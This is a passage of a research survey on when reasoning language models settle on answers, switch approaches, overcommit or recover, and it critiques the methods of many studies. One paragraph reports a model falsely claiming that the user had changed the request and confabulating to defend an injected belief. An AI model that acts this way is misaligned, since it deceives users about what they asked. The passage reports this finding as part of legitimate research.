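Longer reasoning helped both models much more than it hurt them. R1-32B gained almost 28 points by 12,000 tokens and then lost less than one.

The paper also reports that negative flips outnumber positive ones from about 7,000 tokens, but its flip counts are inconsistent with its accuracy figures. Each negative flip removes one right answer and each positive flip adds one, so the difference between them must equal the change in the number of right answers. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the paper counts 24 positive and 79 negative flips for R1-32B, which would be a net loss of 55 right answers on a test of 60 problems. Yet accuracy fell by the equivalent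 of about half a problem. The crossover at 7,000 tokens is therefore unreliable, although the slight fall in accuracy at the end doesn't depend on it.

Zhou and colleagues then read 80 randomly chosen negative flips by R1-32B on AIME. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached 220, flagged a possible overcount, and changed the answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a different valid method but made a mistake carrying it out. The remaining 10 were artefacts of long generation, in which the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

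So in about two thirds of the negative flips, the model really did abandon a right answer. That share doesn't cover all failures. R1-32B still got 45% of the problems wrong at the largest budget, and a problem that it never had right cannot produce a negative flip. The sample therefore leaves out the plainest kind of overcommitment, in which a model starts with a wrong answer and keeps it. The 80 flips came from 60 problems, so some problems contributed more than one. Some of the reconsiderations may also have started from a "Wait" that the researchers had inserted.

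To check for this last effect, the researchers looked at traces that R1-32B had made long without being prompted to. Accuracy fell from 71.9% for traces under 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those over 12,000. But the longer traces came mostly from harder problems, so this comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

### Comparing traces of the same question

Problem difficulty affects every comparison between right and wrong answers. Hard problems cause more errors and also give a model more reason to change approach, so switches and errors would go together even if switching were harmless. Wang and colleagues' counts rose with difficulty, as did those in *SmartSwitch* (2025), which treats any thought shorter than 100 tokens as underthinking. The bias may sometimes run the other way. *First Try Matters* (2025) counted reflections after the first candidate answer and found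 more of them on easier problems, perhaps because a model reaches a first answer sooner on those and has more room left for checking.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show that a pooled comparison can be very misleading. They trained small models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces on competition mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They counted a trace as having a shift if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its plan. Only 6.3% of traces met both conditions. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a shift and 16.4% in traces without one.

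Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks. About 83% of the traces with shifts were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, a gap of 18 points. Comparing traces of the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. In crosswords, traces with shifts were 11 points more accurate overall but only 3 points more accurate on the same clue, a difference small enough to be chance.

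The length limit may partly explain the remaining 8 points. The mathematics prompt allowed 750 tokens, and a model that changes its plan halfway through may not have room to complete the new one. In Wang and colleagues' AIME data, R1's switch words were on average 580 tokens apart.

The limit also makes it hard to conclude that shifts are rare in long reasoning. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave R1 the same prompt format, it solved only about half of MATH-500, although it had solved 92.5% of the hardest level in Wang and colleagues' tests. The paper gives two rates of shifting for R1 on these problems, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in an appendix. GPT-4o's instructions also stated that shifts are rare. Human annotators who labelled 20 traces agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

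### When reconsidering pays

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration deliberately, by running each problem a second time with a sentence that told the model to think again. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, but the result varied with the model. The middle columns of this table follow from the paper's counts of answers that changed between the two runs.

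| Model | First run | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 17% | 34% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 37% | 22% | 40.0% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% right would have fallen to about 66%. Only the larger Qwen model corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it lost right ones. The smallest model gained 15 points on the fifth of its answers where it had been least certain, and 6 points on the rest. But only 20% of its first answers in that fifth were right, so a smaller share of them could change from right to wrong.

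Unprompted revision looks better in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 open models. Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt far more often than comparable models without reasoning training. But text-only traces that expressed doubt were 14 points less accurate than those that didn't.

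The researchers then drew eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from a single small reasoning model and compared traces of the same problem. Doubt was no longer associated with lower accuracy. Traces that considered alternatives were 5 points more accurate, and traces with a self-correction were 27 points more accurate.

This last figure is probably too favourable. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it may have been more likely to label a revision a correction if the trace ended in the right answer. And as Nyandwi and colleagues point out, a trace already going well may both show the behaviour and end in the right answer.

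Self-correction also differs from a change of plan, because it includes repairing one faulty line while keeping the same approach. Considering alternatives is closer to switching, and its advantage was small. A model could benefit from repairing its steps while gaining little from changing its approach, so the result doesn't contradict the 8-point loss in the million-trace study.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured abandoned work more directly. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a graph of steps, marking the branches the reasoning model had abandoned. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of steps in those branches. To remove the effect of question difficulty, they subtracted each question's average from both the fraction and the accuracy before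 correlating the two.

Traces with a lower failed-step fraction more often reached the right answer, in all ten models and in both mathematics and science. Shorter traces and traces with less rechecking also tended to do better, but less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did better in mathematics when it rechecked more. When Feng and colleagues drew 64 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by up to 10%.

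Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole association between abandoned work and wrong answers. It is still unclear which causes the other, because a trace that happens to begin badly has more to abandon. Some switches may also be wasteful without causing wrong answers. After the training in *SteadyThought* (2026), models switched less even on problems they had solved both before and after it.

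### Steady and wrong

A model that adopts a wrong idea immediately and never abandons it produces no switches to count. *OptimalThinkingBench* gives an example from a model that does no separate reasoning. The model wrote that it would use breadth-first search, a systematic way of exploring possible routes, then declared its first attempt correct without checking it or trying another. Counting switches does not distinguish this answer from a short, efficient and correct one.

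The more elaborate measures have the same gap. The failed-step fraction counts only abandoned steps as failures, and Feng and colleagues note that a trace can therefore end in a wrong answer with every step marked successful. The underthinking score is zero for a response with no correct thought, and a model that was never right cannot have a negative flip. A trace that is overcommitted from the start gets the best possible score on all three. A researcher who relies on these measures will find indecision but miss much of the overcommitment, and could easily conclude that models mainly need to switch less.

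A model can also be overcommitted when its reasoning contains many words such as "wait", if the reflections they introduce leave the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* calls such reflections confirmatory and finds that the accuracy of the first candidate answer largely determines that of the last.

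## Reading off the answer before the reasoning ends

Switch counts don't reveal when a model is steadily wrong, so researchers also need to know which answer it favours at each point in a trace. Several groups measured this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Some models settled in the first fifth of a trace and others only near the end, but much of the conflict comes from how each group defines settling.

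### Three ways to find the current answer

The usual method is to take forced answers. After each sentence, researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add the opening of an answer such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes next. This gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the model's answer without any reasoning. The commitment point comes just after the last switch, at

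$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \ne A_{i+1} \,\}.$$

If only a few answers are possible, researchers can compute the model's preference directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write some working before its verdict. At each token they calculated

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

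They counted the model as settled once δ gave its eventual verdict a probability of at least 88% and never favoured the other side again. On average this happened 17 tokens before the verdict appeared, at about token 43. They did not test for commitment by letting the model continue from each point, because it always chose the most probable token. Any continuation would have reproduced the rest of the original trace, and the model would have seemed committed from its first word.

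Researchers can also read the model's activations, the internal values it computes at each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the answer has settled. A probe can run while the model is still writing, whereas forced answers need an extra run for every sentence. But the probe's training labels often come from forced answers, and when they do, agreement between the two methods isn't independent confirmation. Probes may also fail to generalize to new prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one form of their task that recovered δ on that form with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96, but probes did worse on forms absent from their training data.

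Researchers can also measure how uncertain a model's prediction of each token is. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token, the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is near zero when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Measuring entropy requires only a single trace and no access to the model's internals. But it doesn't show which answer the model is most likely to give, and it can be high when the uncertainty is only between two wordings of the same answer.

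### How often the answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after the last change. Behaviour varied widely around these averages.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Traces in which the answer changed | Changes per trace | Changes per trace, unsmoothed |
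|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 0.61 | 3.59 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Numeric answer | 76.5% | 1.64 | 7.15 |

The sample had 500 numeric problems and 1,000 examples of each of the other tasks, so the 32% average is weighted towards tasks on which the answer rarely changes. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 60 percentage points on numeric problems, compared with 15 on multiple choice. On numeric problems, then, the model clearly did not choose its answer first and explain it afterwards.

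The first two columns of figures rely on smoothing, which ignores a new answer until the model has held it for several sentences in a row. Without smoothing, the numeric traces averaged more than seven changes, most of them very brief. Some of these changes are probably trivial, because the researchers recorded only the most probable answer for multiple choice and numeric problems. When two answers are almost tied, the recorded answer can switch back and forth while the probabilities hardly move. Smoothing removes this noise, but it would also hide real indecision in a model that takes up ideas and drops them within a sentence or two.

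### Wrong answers that never move

Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Accuracy was 5.2%, yet the smoothed answer never changed in 48.9% of traces. Even if every correct answer came from that group, 43.7% of all traces would have kept the same wrong answer throughout. Without smoothing, this minimum is 34%.

These may not all be cases of overcommitment, since a small model given questions far beyond its knowledge may have no better answer than its weak first guess.

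Wrong answers can also settle well before the end on problems within a model's ability. In Lorup's tests of Qwen3.5-9B, the answer settled within the first 36% of the reasoning in half of all traces. In traces with wrong answers, 59% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled, not much less than the 65% to 67% in traces with right answers. Long rechecking that doesn't change the answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right. Similarly, *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that when models reasoned about images, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it in about a third of errors.

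### One decisive sentence

The change from having no answer to having one can be abrupt. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced answers from three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. After each sentence *i* they recorded the model's confidence $p_i$, using the probability of the answer's first token, and placed the boundary at the largest single rise:

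$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The timing of this rise depended more on the model than on the task. It often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Google's Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

Before the boundary, models were sometimes confident in other answers. In the gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, about 59% had no such rival answer, 26% had one and 15% had two or more. Median length was 428 tokens for traces with no rival and 904 for those with at least two. Separate traces of the same problem mostly produced the same rivals, which suggests that particular problems tend to lead to particular mistakes rather than random ones.

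The researchers kept only traces in which the model answered incorrectly without reasoning and its confidence in the right answer then rose by at least 0.5. This excludes questions the model could answer immediately and should also exclude most traces in which the model stays wrong or never settles on an answer. The boundary therefore describes how successful reasoning arrives at an answer, and we can learn little from it about how either failure unfolds.

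Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer. They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later reasoning clearly matters less, but errors in it still changed the answer in 28% of runs at the higher rate. The comparison is also uneven, because the runs with a damaged ending kept an intact beginning, which was enough on its own to produce the answer, while the runs with a damaged beginning had no later text that might have corrected the errors.

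### Why another study finds late commitment

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found almost the reverse. The study used versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small model, that its developers had released from three successive training stages. Each version wrote out its working for 77 additions of four- or six-digit numbers. Dalton then forced every version to answer from successive points in every trace, including traces written by the other versions, and counted a trace as committed from the first point after which every forced answer was correct. Across the combinations of writing version, answering version and problem length, between 0% and 18.8% of traces were committed halfway through the reasoning, and between 0% and 44.4% were committed after 80% of it. Even at the end, the share ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%.

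Different definitions of commitment account for part of the difference. A model that settles on a wrong sum at the start and keeps it would count as committed under Datta and colleagues' definition but never under Dalton's.

| Study | When the model counts as settled | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, numeric problems | The forced answer stops changing | With about half the reasoning left |
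| Lorup | The forced answer stops changing, checked every 2,048 tokens | Median of 36% of the way through |
| Scalena and colleagues | Confidence makes its largest jump | 13% to 68% of the way through, depending on the model |
| Dalton | Every later forced answer is correct | After 80% of the reasoning in most traces, if at all |

Zhou and colleagues use "commitment" in yet another sense, to mean the probability that the answer would be correct if the model stopped now. Commitment in this sense could be high at one sentence and low at the next.

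Requiring every later answer to be correct is also strict. Each of Dalton's traces had roughly 28 units of reasoning, so about 14 points remained after the halfway mark. If a model gave the right forced answer 90% of the time at each of those points, independently, only $0.9^{14} \approx 23\%$ of traces would pass at halfway. The smoothing that Datta and colleagues use would ignore most of those errors.

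But isolated slips are not the whole explanation. The models could often give the right sum straight from the question, but their accuracy dropped sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable through much of the trace, and recovered near the end. Written addition produces many numbers that are not the answer, such as column totals and partly assembled sums, and a model that must answer at once may give one of them. Multiple-choice questions have less of this problem because the working doesn't keep producing new candidate answers. The drop may therefore reflect how the question interrupts the working, and Dalton warns against reading it as the loss of an answer the model had known.

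### What forced answers can distort

Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt that forces an answer pushes the model to commit to one it might otherwise have kept evaluating. A model that would have kept evaluating alternatives can therefore appear to have settled on one.

The token limit for a forced answer also affects when a model appears to commit. Some models start a forced answer with more reasoning. If the limit is high, such a model can finish the problem and appear to have reached the answer before it was interrupted. A very low limit cuts it off before it answers, so it appears not to have reached one. Dalton allowed 16 tokens at intermediate points and excluded responses that resumed the calculation, while Scalena and colleagues allowed 64 tokens. Neither choice is wrong, but they could give different commitment points for the same model.

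Measuring confidence by the first token avoids the length problem, but different answers can share a first token. For example, 49 and 420 may both begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded traces where this happened, about 9% overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025. Gemma sometimes ended with an expression such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, which begins the same way as the intermediate guess 21. Datta and colleagues restricted their numeric task to problems with single-token answers. This makes the readings cleaner but excludes long sums like Dalton's, where partial results may do the most harm.

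Finally, a forced answer usually records only the model's top answer. If the model's confidence in that answer falls from 95% to 55%, the recorded answer stays the same, so a trace that looks steady may include points where the answer nearly changed.

### A direct test of two kinds of failure

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *How Language Models Fail* that reasoning fails in two distinct ways. A model either locks onto a wrong path early ("committed failure") or never settles on a path ("persistent uncertainty"). These seem very close to overcommitment and indecision. The study covers more models than most.

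The researchers used token uncertainty instead of forced answers. For each question, they took one trace and calculated five measures, including entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They averaged each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and also took its most extreme value. A simple statistical classifier used the resulting ten numbers to predict which traces would end in a wrong answer. They then repeated this with the full trace.

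They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots how many flagged traces really fail against how many failures the classifier catches. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate. For an early window of *T* tokens, the comparison of interest is

$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(\text{first } T \text{ tokens}) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{full trace}).$$

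They argue that if a model commits to a wrong path early, the warning signs should also appear early, and later text should only dilute them. Some early window should then predict the error better than the full trace does, and the best such window marks what they call the "commitment point". If the model remains uncertain, every part of the trace should add information, so the full trace should predict errors best.

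Gemma4-31B on programming problems fits the first description. The first 256 tokens gave a score of 0.43, and the full trace gave 0.37. Llama 3.1-8B on MATH-500 fits the second, with 0.76 from the first 128 tokens and 0.82 from the full trace. Thoria and colleagues classed 14 of 23 configurations as committed and nine as persistent, where each configuration pairs a model with all or part of a test. All 14 committed configurations had a positive difference, with a reported *p*-value of about 0.00006. The pooled difference was +0.013, with a 95% interval from +0.005 to +0.020.

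#### Why the test proves less than it seems to

The 14-of-14 result could not have come out differently, because a configuration counts as committed only if an early window beats the full trace, and the sign test repeats that comparison. The 20 of 23 configurations that match the broader prediction include the same 14. The researchers could have avoided this circularity by sorting the configurations on half of the questions and testing them on the other half.

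The pooled difference has the same flaw, because it covers only the 14 committed configurations. An average of results chosen for being positive will be positive even if early windows have no real advantage. The difference is also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Choosing the best window afterwards adds to the bias. A configuration counted as weakly committed if the estimated probability that the difference was positive was at least about 80%. If there were no real difference, any one window would pass about 20% of the time, but at least one of six independent windows would pass $1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$ of the time. The windows overlap, so the true chance lies between those figures, as does the observed share of 14 out of 23 (61%).

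Three of the 14 committed configurations come from Gemma4-31B on MATH-500. Across the full set of problems, no early window beat the full trace. The researchers then split the problems by difficulty, arguing that the total mixed different modes, and got three committed configurations and one persistent one. Without the split, the count is 11 committed and nine persistent.

The boundary between the classes is also hard to defend. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o counts as committed with an advantage of 0.005, while Qwen3.5-9B counts as persistent even though its first 400 tokens beat the full trace by 0.029, because that larger advantage was less certain statistically. GPT-4o's supposed commitment point was at 1,024 tokens, and its score at 2,048 was the same as the full trace's, so its traces had evidently ended by then. A window that covers most of a trace will differ little from the whole, which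 makes a tiny difference look reliable.

The evidence is stronger for Gemma4-31B on programming, where the interval for the best window ran from +0.015 to +0.105, though it isn't adjusted for picking the best of several windows. But even a real early advantage wouldn't show that a model had committed to a wrong path. Hard questions may make the first few hundred tokens more uncertain, and a classifier could use that uncertainty to predict failure whatever the model did next.

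#### Configurations are not traces

The classes describe how well a classifier works across hundreds of traces, not what happened in any one of them. A committed configuration could include many traces in which the model moved between answers, and a persistent one could include many in which it held the same wrong answer throughout. The same model can also fall into different classes on different tasks. GPT-OSS-20B is committed on MATH-500 and programming but persistent on school arithmetic and graduate science.

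Persistent uncertainty also differs from switching between answers. A model can be unsure of its next token while consistently favoring the same answer, and it can switch answers while being confident in each one. In the MATH-500 traces of Scalena and colleagues, the rival answers that gpt-oss-20b later abandoned had an average probability of 0.69. The uncertainty measures that Thoria and colleagues used do not track the answer, so they could not distinguish such a trace from one in which the answer never changed.

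The framework makes one prediction that the sorting rule doesn't guarantee. A committed model should repeat the same wrong answer when it attempts a question again, so agreement between attempts should be a poor guide to correctness, and adding token uncertainty should help more than it does for a persistent model. The researchers tested three configurations on GPQA with 15 attempts at each question. In all three, agreement predicted failure far better than token uncertainty, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42. Adding uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 in the committed configuration and by 0.035 and 0.045 in the persistent ones. This is the opposite of the order the framework suggests, though all three gains are within the range of chance.

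They also tried skipping the extra attempts on questions where a single trace looked confident. They could skip 30% in the committed configuration without missing a failure, but only 20% in one persistent configuration. Skipping 30% in the persistent configuration missed only about two of 24 failures, which is very little evidence for using different policies for the two kinds of failure.

### Words of doubt and changes of answer

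Scalena and colleagues found that three models opened a similar proportion of sentences with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" before and after the commitment boundary, where the model's answer settles. No word's frequency shifted in the same direction in all three models. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent of these words on both sides. A switch count based on these words would therefore include a good deal of rechecking that did not change the answer.

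Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied the same gap using the answers that models write. They collected about 3,000 traces from each of three 32-billion-parameter models, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. A language model then marked each sentence that proposed an answer and where the reasoning could plausibly have stopped.

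| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Times those traces proposed it | Traces with three or more answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 2.7% |
| Distilled R1 | 87.6% | 4.7 | 3.1% |

After each proposed answer except the last, the model's next word was one like "wait", "but" or "hmm" at least half the time. Most of these doubts evidently led back to the same answer. The definition used here usually doesn't count this as indecision, because the model kept its answer.

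These figures may make the models look steadier than they were. Cheng and colleagues excluded tentative guesses such as "maybe the answer is 12", as well as traces that ran out of tokens, which might show the most indecision. A model can also try several approaches before it proposes any answer. If most changes happen before the first stated answer, that would help reconcile the table with the frequent changes Datta and colleagues found on numeric problems.

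Cheng and colleagues then asked whether a model's confidence controls this rechecking. After each proposed answer, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings, which gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's activations as it wrote. When they added it after a proposed answer mid-trace, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average and proposed about four fewer answers. Subtracting it led to about 2,500 more tokens and nearly five more proposed answers. Accuracy changed little either way.

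Adjusting a single quantity makes a model recheck its answer more or less often, which resembles moving it along a single scale of readiness to give up a hypothesis. But most traces contained only one answer, so the adjustment mainly changed how often the models returned to that answer, not how readily they replaced it.

Timing may matter. When the researchers added a weaker version of the same direction from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they waited 5,000 tokens before adding it, accuracy was 79.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that becomes confident too early fails to reconsider pivotal steps. If so, adding the direction early caused overcommitment. But the drop amounts to about six traces in 120, and the distilled R1 model did worse with the delay than without it.

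The researchers also looked at traces they had not altered. In wrong traces from Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they stopped at an answer, while the internal signal was moderately related. In the distilled R1 model, the internal signal was unrelated to stopping across right and wrong traces combined. Intervening on the signal still changed how much that model rechecked, so an intervention can work through a signal that plays little part in when the model ordinarily stops.

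## Experiments that alter the reasoning partway

Finished traces alone leave it unclear whether switching causes errors or merely accompanies them. Researchers can test this more directly by changing a trace partway through and letting the model continue. They keep the question and the earlier text the same, sample several continuations with and without the change, and compare how many reach the right answer. The results still depend on which traces they alter and who wrote any text they insert.

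### Planted errors

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts a model's reactions to a planted error into three types. In one example, the researchers replace a correct step about mitochondria with the claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. The model may ignore the false step and keep reasoning about mitochondria, point out the mistake, or accept it and answer wrongly, which is the only one of the three reactions that resembles overcommitment.

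*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the correct final answer even after an injected error has corrupted their written reasoning. But a planted error may be easier to reject than one the model makes itself. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), the researchers tell a second model to act as an "evil mathematician" and write a plausible but wrong next step. The model being tested might never have written that step, whereas it is quite likely to repeat its own mistakes.

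Errors planted in the activations can be harder to correct. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a small distilled version of R1 was asked to write a haiku about a quark while the researchers injected the concept "antibiotic" into its internal state. Even with a warning about the true topic, the model falsely wrote that the user had changed the request to antibiotics, and it produced an antibiotic haiku. Someone reading only the trace would think the model was responding sensibly to a correction, when it was explaining away the evidence in its prompt.

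### Continuing from a wrong start

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle their own mistakes. They collected traces in which a small distilled version of R1 had failed AIME 2024 problems, kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of each, and had the same model continue 16 times from each point. Accuracy fell as the wrong beginning got longer. They call this "tunnel vision" and conclude that early tokens commit the model to a poor line of reasoning.

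However, some decline is almost unavoidable, because the researchers chose traces that they knew had failed. Let $\Phi_t$ again be the probability that a trace will end correctly, given the reasoning up to token *t*, and let *p* be its value at the start. Among traces that end wrong, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_t \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{p - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_t^2]}{1-p}.$$

Since $\Phi_t$ is a martingale, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi_t^2]$ can't fall as the trace goes on. So if the continuations use the same settings as the original traces, the average success rate from the beginnings of failed traces can't rise as those beginnings get longer.

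Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Half its traces open with an idea that succeeds in 70% of cases, and half with an idea that succeeds in 30%. Of the failed traces, 30% began with the better idea and 70% with the worse one. If the model continues from the openings of these failed traces, it succeeds only 42% of the time. This is eight points below its usual accuracy, even though neither opening prevents the model from abandoning its first idea.

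The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative than its direction. If accuracy collapsed after 100 tokens, the opening would have determined the outcome. Wen and colleagues base their conclusion on the downward trend, but accuracy would also decline in a model that recovers quite well.

Comparing several models on the same test partly avoids this problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) compares five versions of a model on 131 MATH-500 questions that each version sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each version continues from the first 10% to 90% of one of its own wrong responses. Accuracy should fall for all five versions as they are given more of the wrong response, but it should fall more slowly for a version that recovers better.

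### Cutting a trace before its first wrong commitment

Chen and colleagues tried to locate the mistake that does the damage. They split each trace into paragraphs and defined the trap as the earliest paragraph containing a wrong commitment. They then looked for later paragraphs where the model questioned the trap, checked it or proposed another approach, which they call self-repair windows. The escape probability is the share of *N* continuations from points after the trap that reach the right answer:

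$$p_{\text{escape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{continuation } n \text{ is correct}].$$

One experiment used 36 continuations per trace, starting from self-repair windows where possible. A separate comparison cut failed traces at different places and measured how often the model then succeeded.

| Model | Cut at the trap | Cut at later self-repair | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
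| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Distilled R1 (8B) | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, removing the trap made success 2.6 times as likely as continuing from a point where the model was already questioning it. This is some of the best evidence that a wrong idea keeps influencing the model because it remains in the text. But the comparison shares a weakness with Wen and colleagues' test. A cut at the trap comes earlier in the trace than a cut at self-repair, and continuing from an earlier point in a failed trace is more likely to succeed anyway. Comparing cuts immediately before and immediately after the trap would isolate its effect better.

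Even without the trap, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 82.5% of attempts. The wrong text had been removed, so it can't fully explain those failures. The model may have made the same mistake again, which would fit the finding by Scalena and colleagues that separate reasoning traces for the same problem tend to produce the same wrong answers.

The position of the trap also complicates the idea of early lock-in. About 44% of traps fell in the first fifth of the trace, but these were the easiest to escape, with success rates of 16% to 20%, compared with 10% to 11% for traps in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leaves more room for correction.

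### How much the 89% figure means

Overall, 89% of wrong traces had a trap, ranging from 93% for Qwen3-4B to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. The traces came from hard problems, each chosen because at least one of the four models had failed it.

A language model, GLM-4.7, labelled the traps. It was given the correct answer and told to "identify exactly one trap", though it could return nothing if no paragraph qualified. Two people agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 labels, but they were checking labels GLM-4.7 had already proposed, and it is easier to agree with a proposed label than to choose the same one independently.

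This definition of a trap also makes a high share likely, because nearly every wrong solution has an earliest serious mistake, and a judge given the answer can usually find it. If a model tries six ideas, finishes none and guesses, its first unjustified leap could still count as a trap, although its main fault was indecision. A trap is evidence of overcommitment only if the model also kept the mistaken idea.

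Chen and colleagues' trap labels often failed to match whether the final answer was right. Before training a model on the labels, they discarded 1,019 of 4,680 traces as inconsistent. In 406 of these, the judge reported a trap that the model never escaped, but the final answer was right. In another 343, the judge marked the trap as escaped, but the answer was wrong. The remaining 270 had wrong answers and no trap. Discarding these 270 guaranteed that every wrong trace in the training data had a trap, so the filter produced the 100% trap rate there on problems that no model solved.

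In the same data, models often escaped traps. On the 200 problems that three of the four models solved, 313 of the 591 remaining traces contained a trap. At most 200 of those 313 traces were wrong, one per problem, so in at least 113 the model escaped and reached the right answer. Nyandwi and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of the failures detected on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for models without reasoning training. The 89% figure covers only traces that ended wrong, so it leaves out such recoveries and doesn't measure how often a trap leads to failure.

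### Restarting from before the mistake

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict where a trace's trap lies and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it. If the predicted chance of escape is at least 60%, they leave the trace unchanged. Otherwise, they cut it before the trap and have the reasoning model continue from there. If the predicted chance is 10% or less, they also make the sampling more random or add an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

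| Model | Average of four ordinary attempts | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| Distilled R1 (8B) | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% |

These are averages over five tests of mathematics and science. The smaller models gained, while the 120-billion-parameter model lost slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasoning is often nearly right, so restarting discards useful work. Their predictor also detected 56% of the large model's traps, compared with 99% of Qwen3-4B's. The restarts added 31% to the total number of tokens.

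Around half or more of GPT-OSS-20B's gain came from simply trying again, rather than from finding the exact place to cut. On four of the five tests, it averaged 71.5% without restarts, 73.9% with restarts at the predicted cuts, and 72.6% to 73.1% when the researchers always cut at the same relative position, such as halfway. Qwen3-4B depended more on the predicted cuts, as fixed ones did not improve its overall results.

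Restarting at every detected trap lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average to 69.1%, below its score with no restarts. Correcting overcommitment by abandoning too much reasoning can evidently cause the same kind of damage as indecision.

### Sending the model back to an abandoned idea

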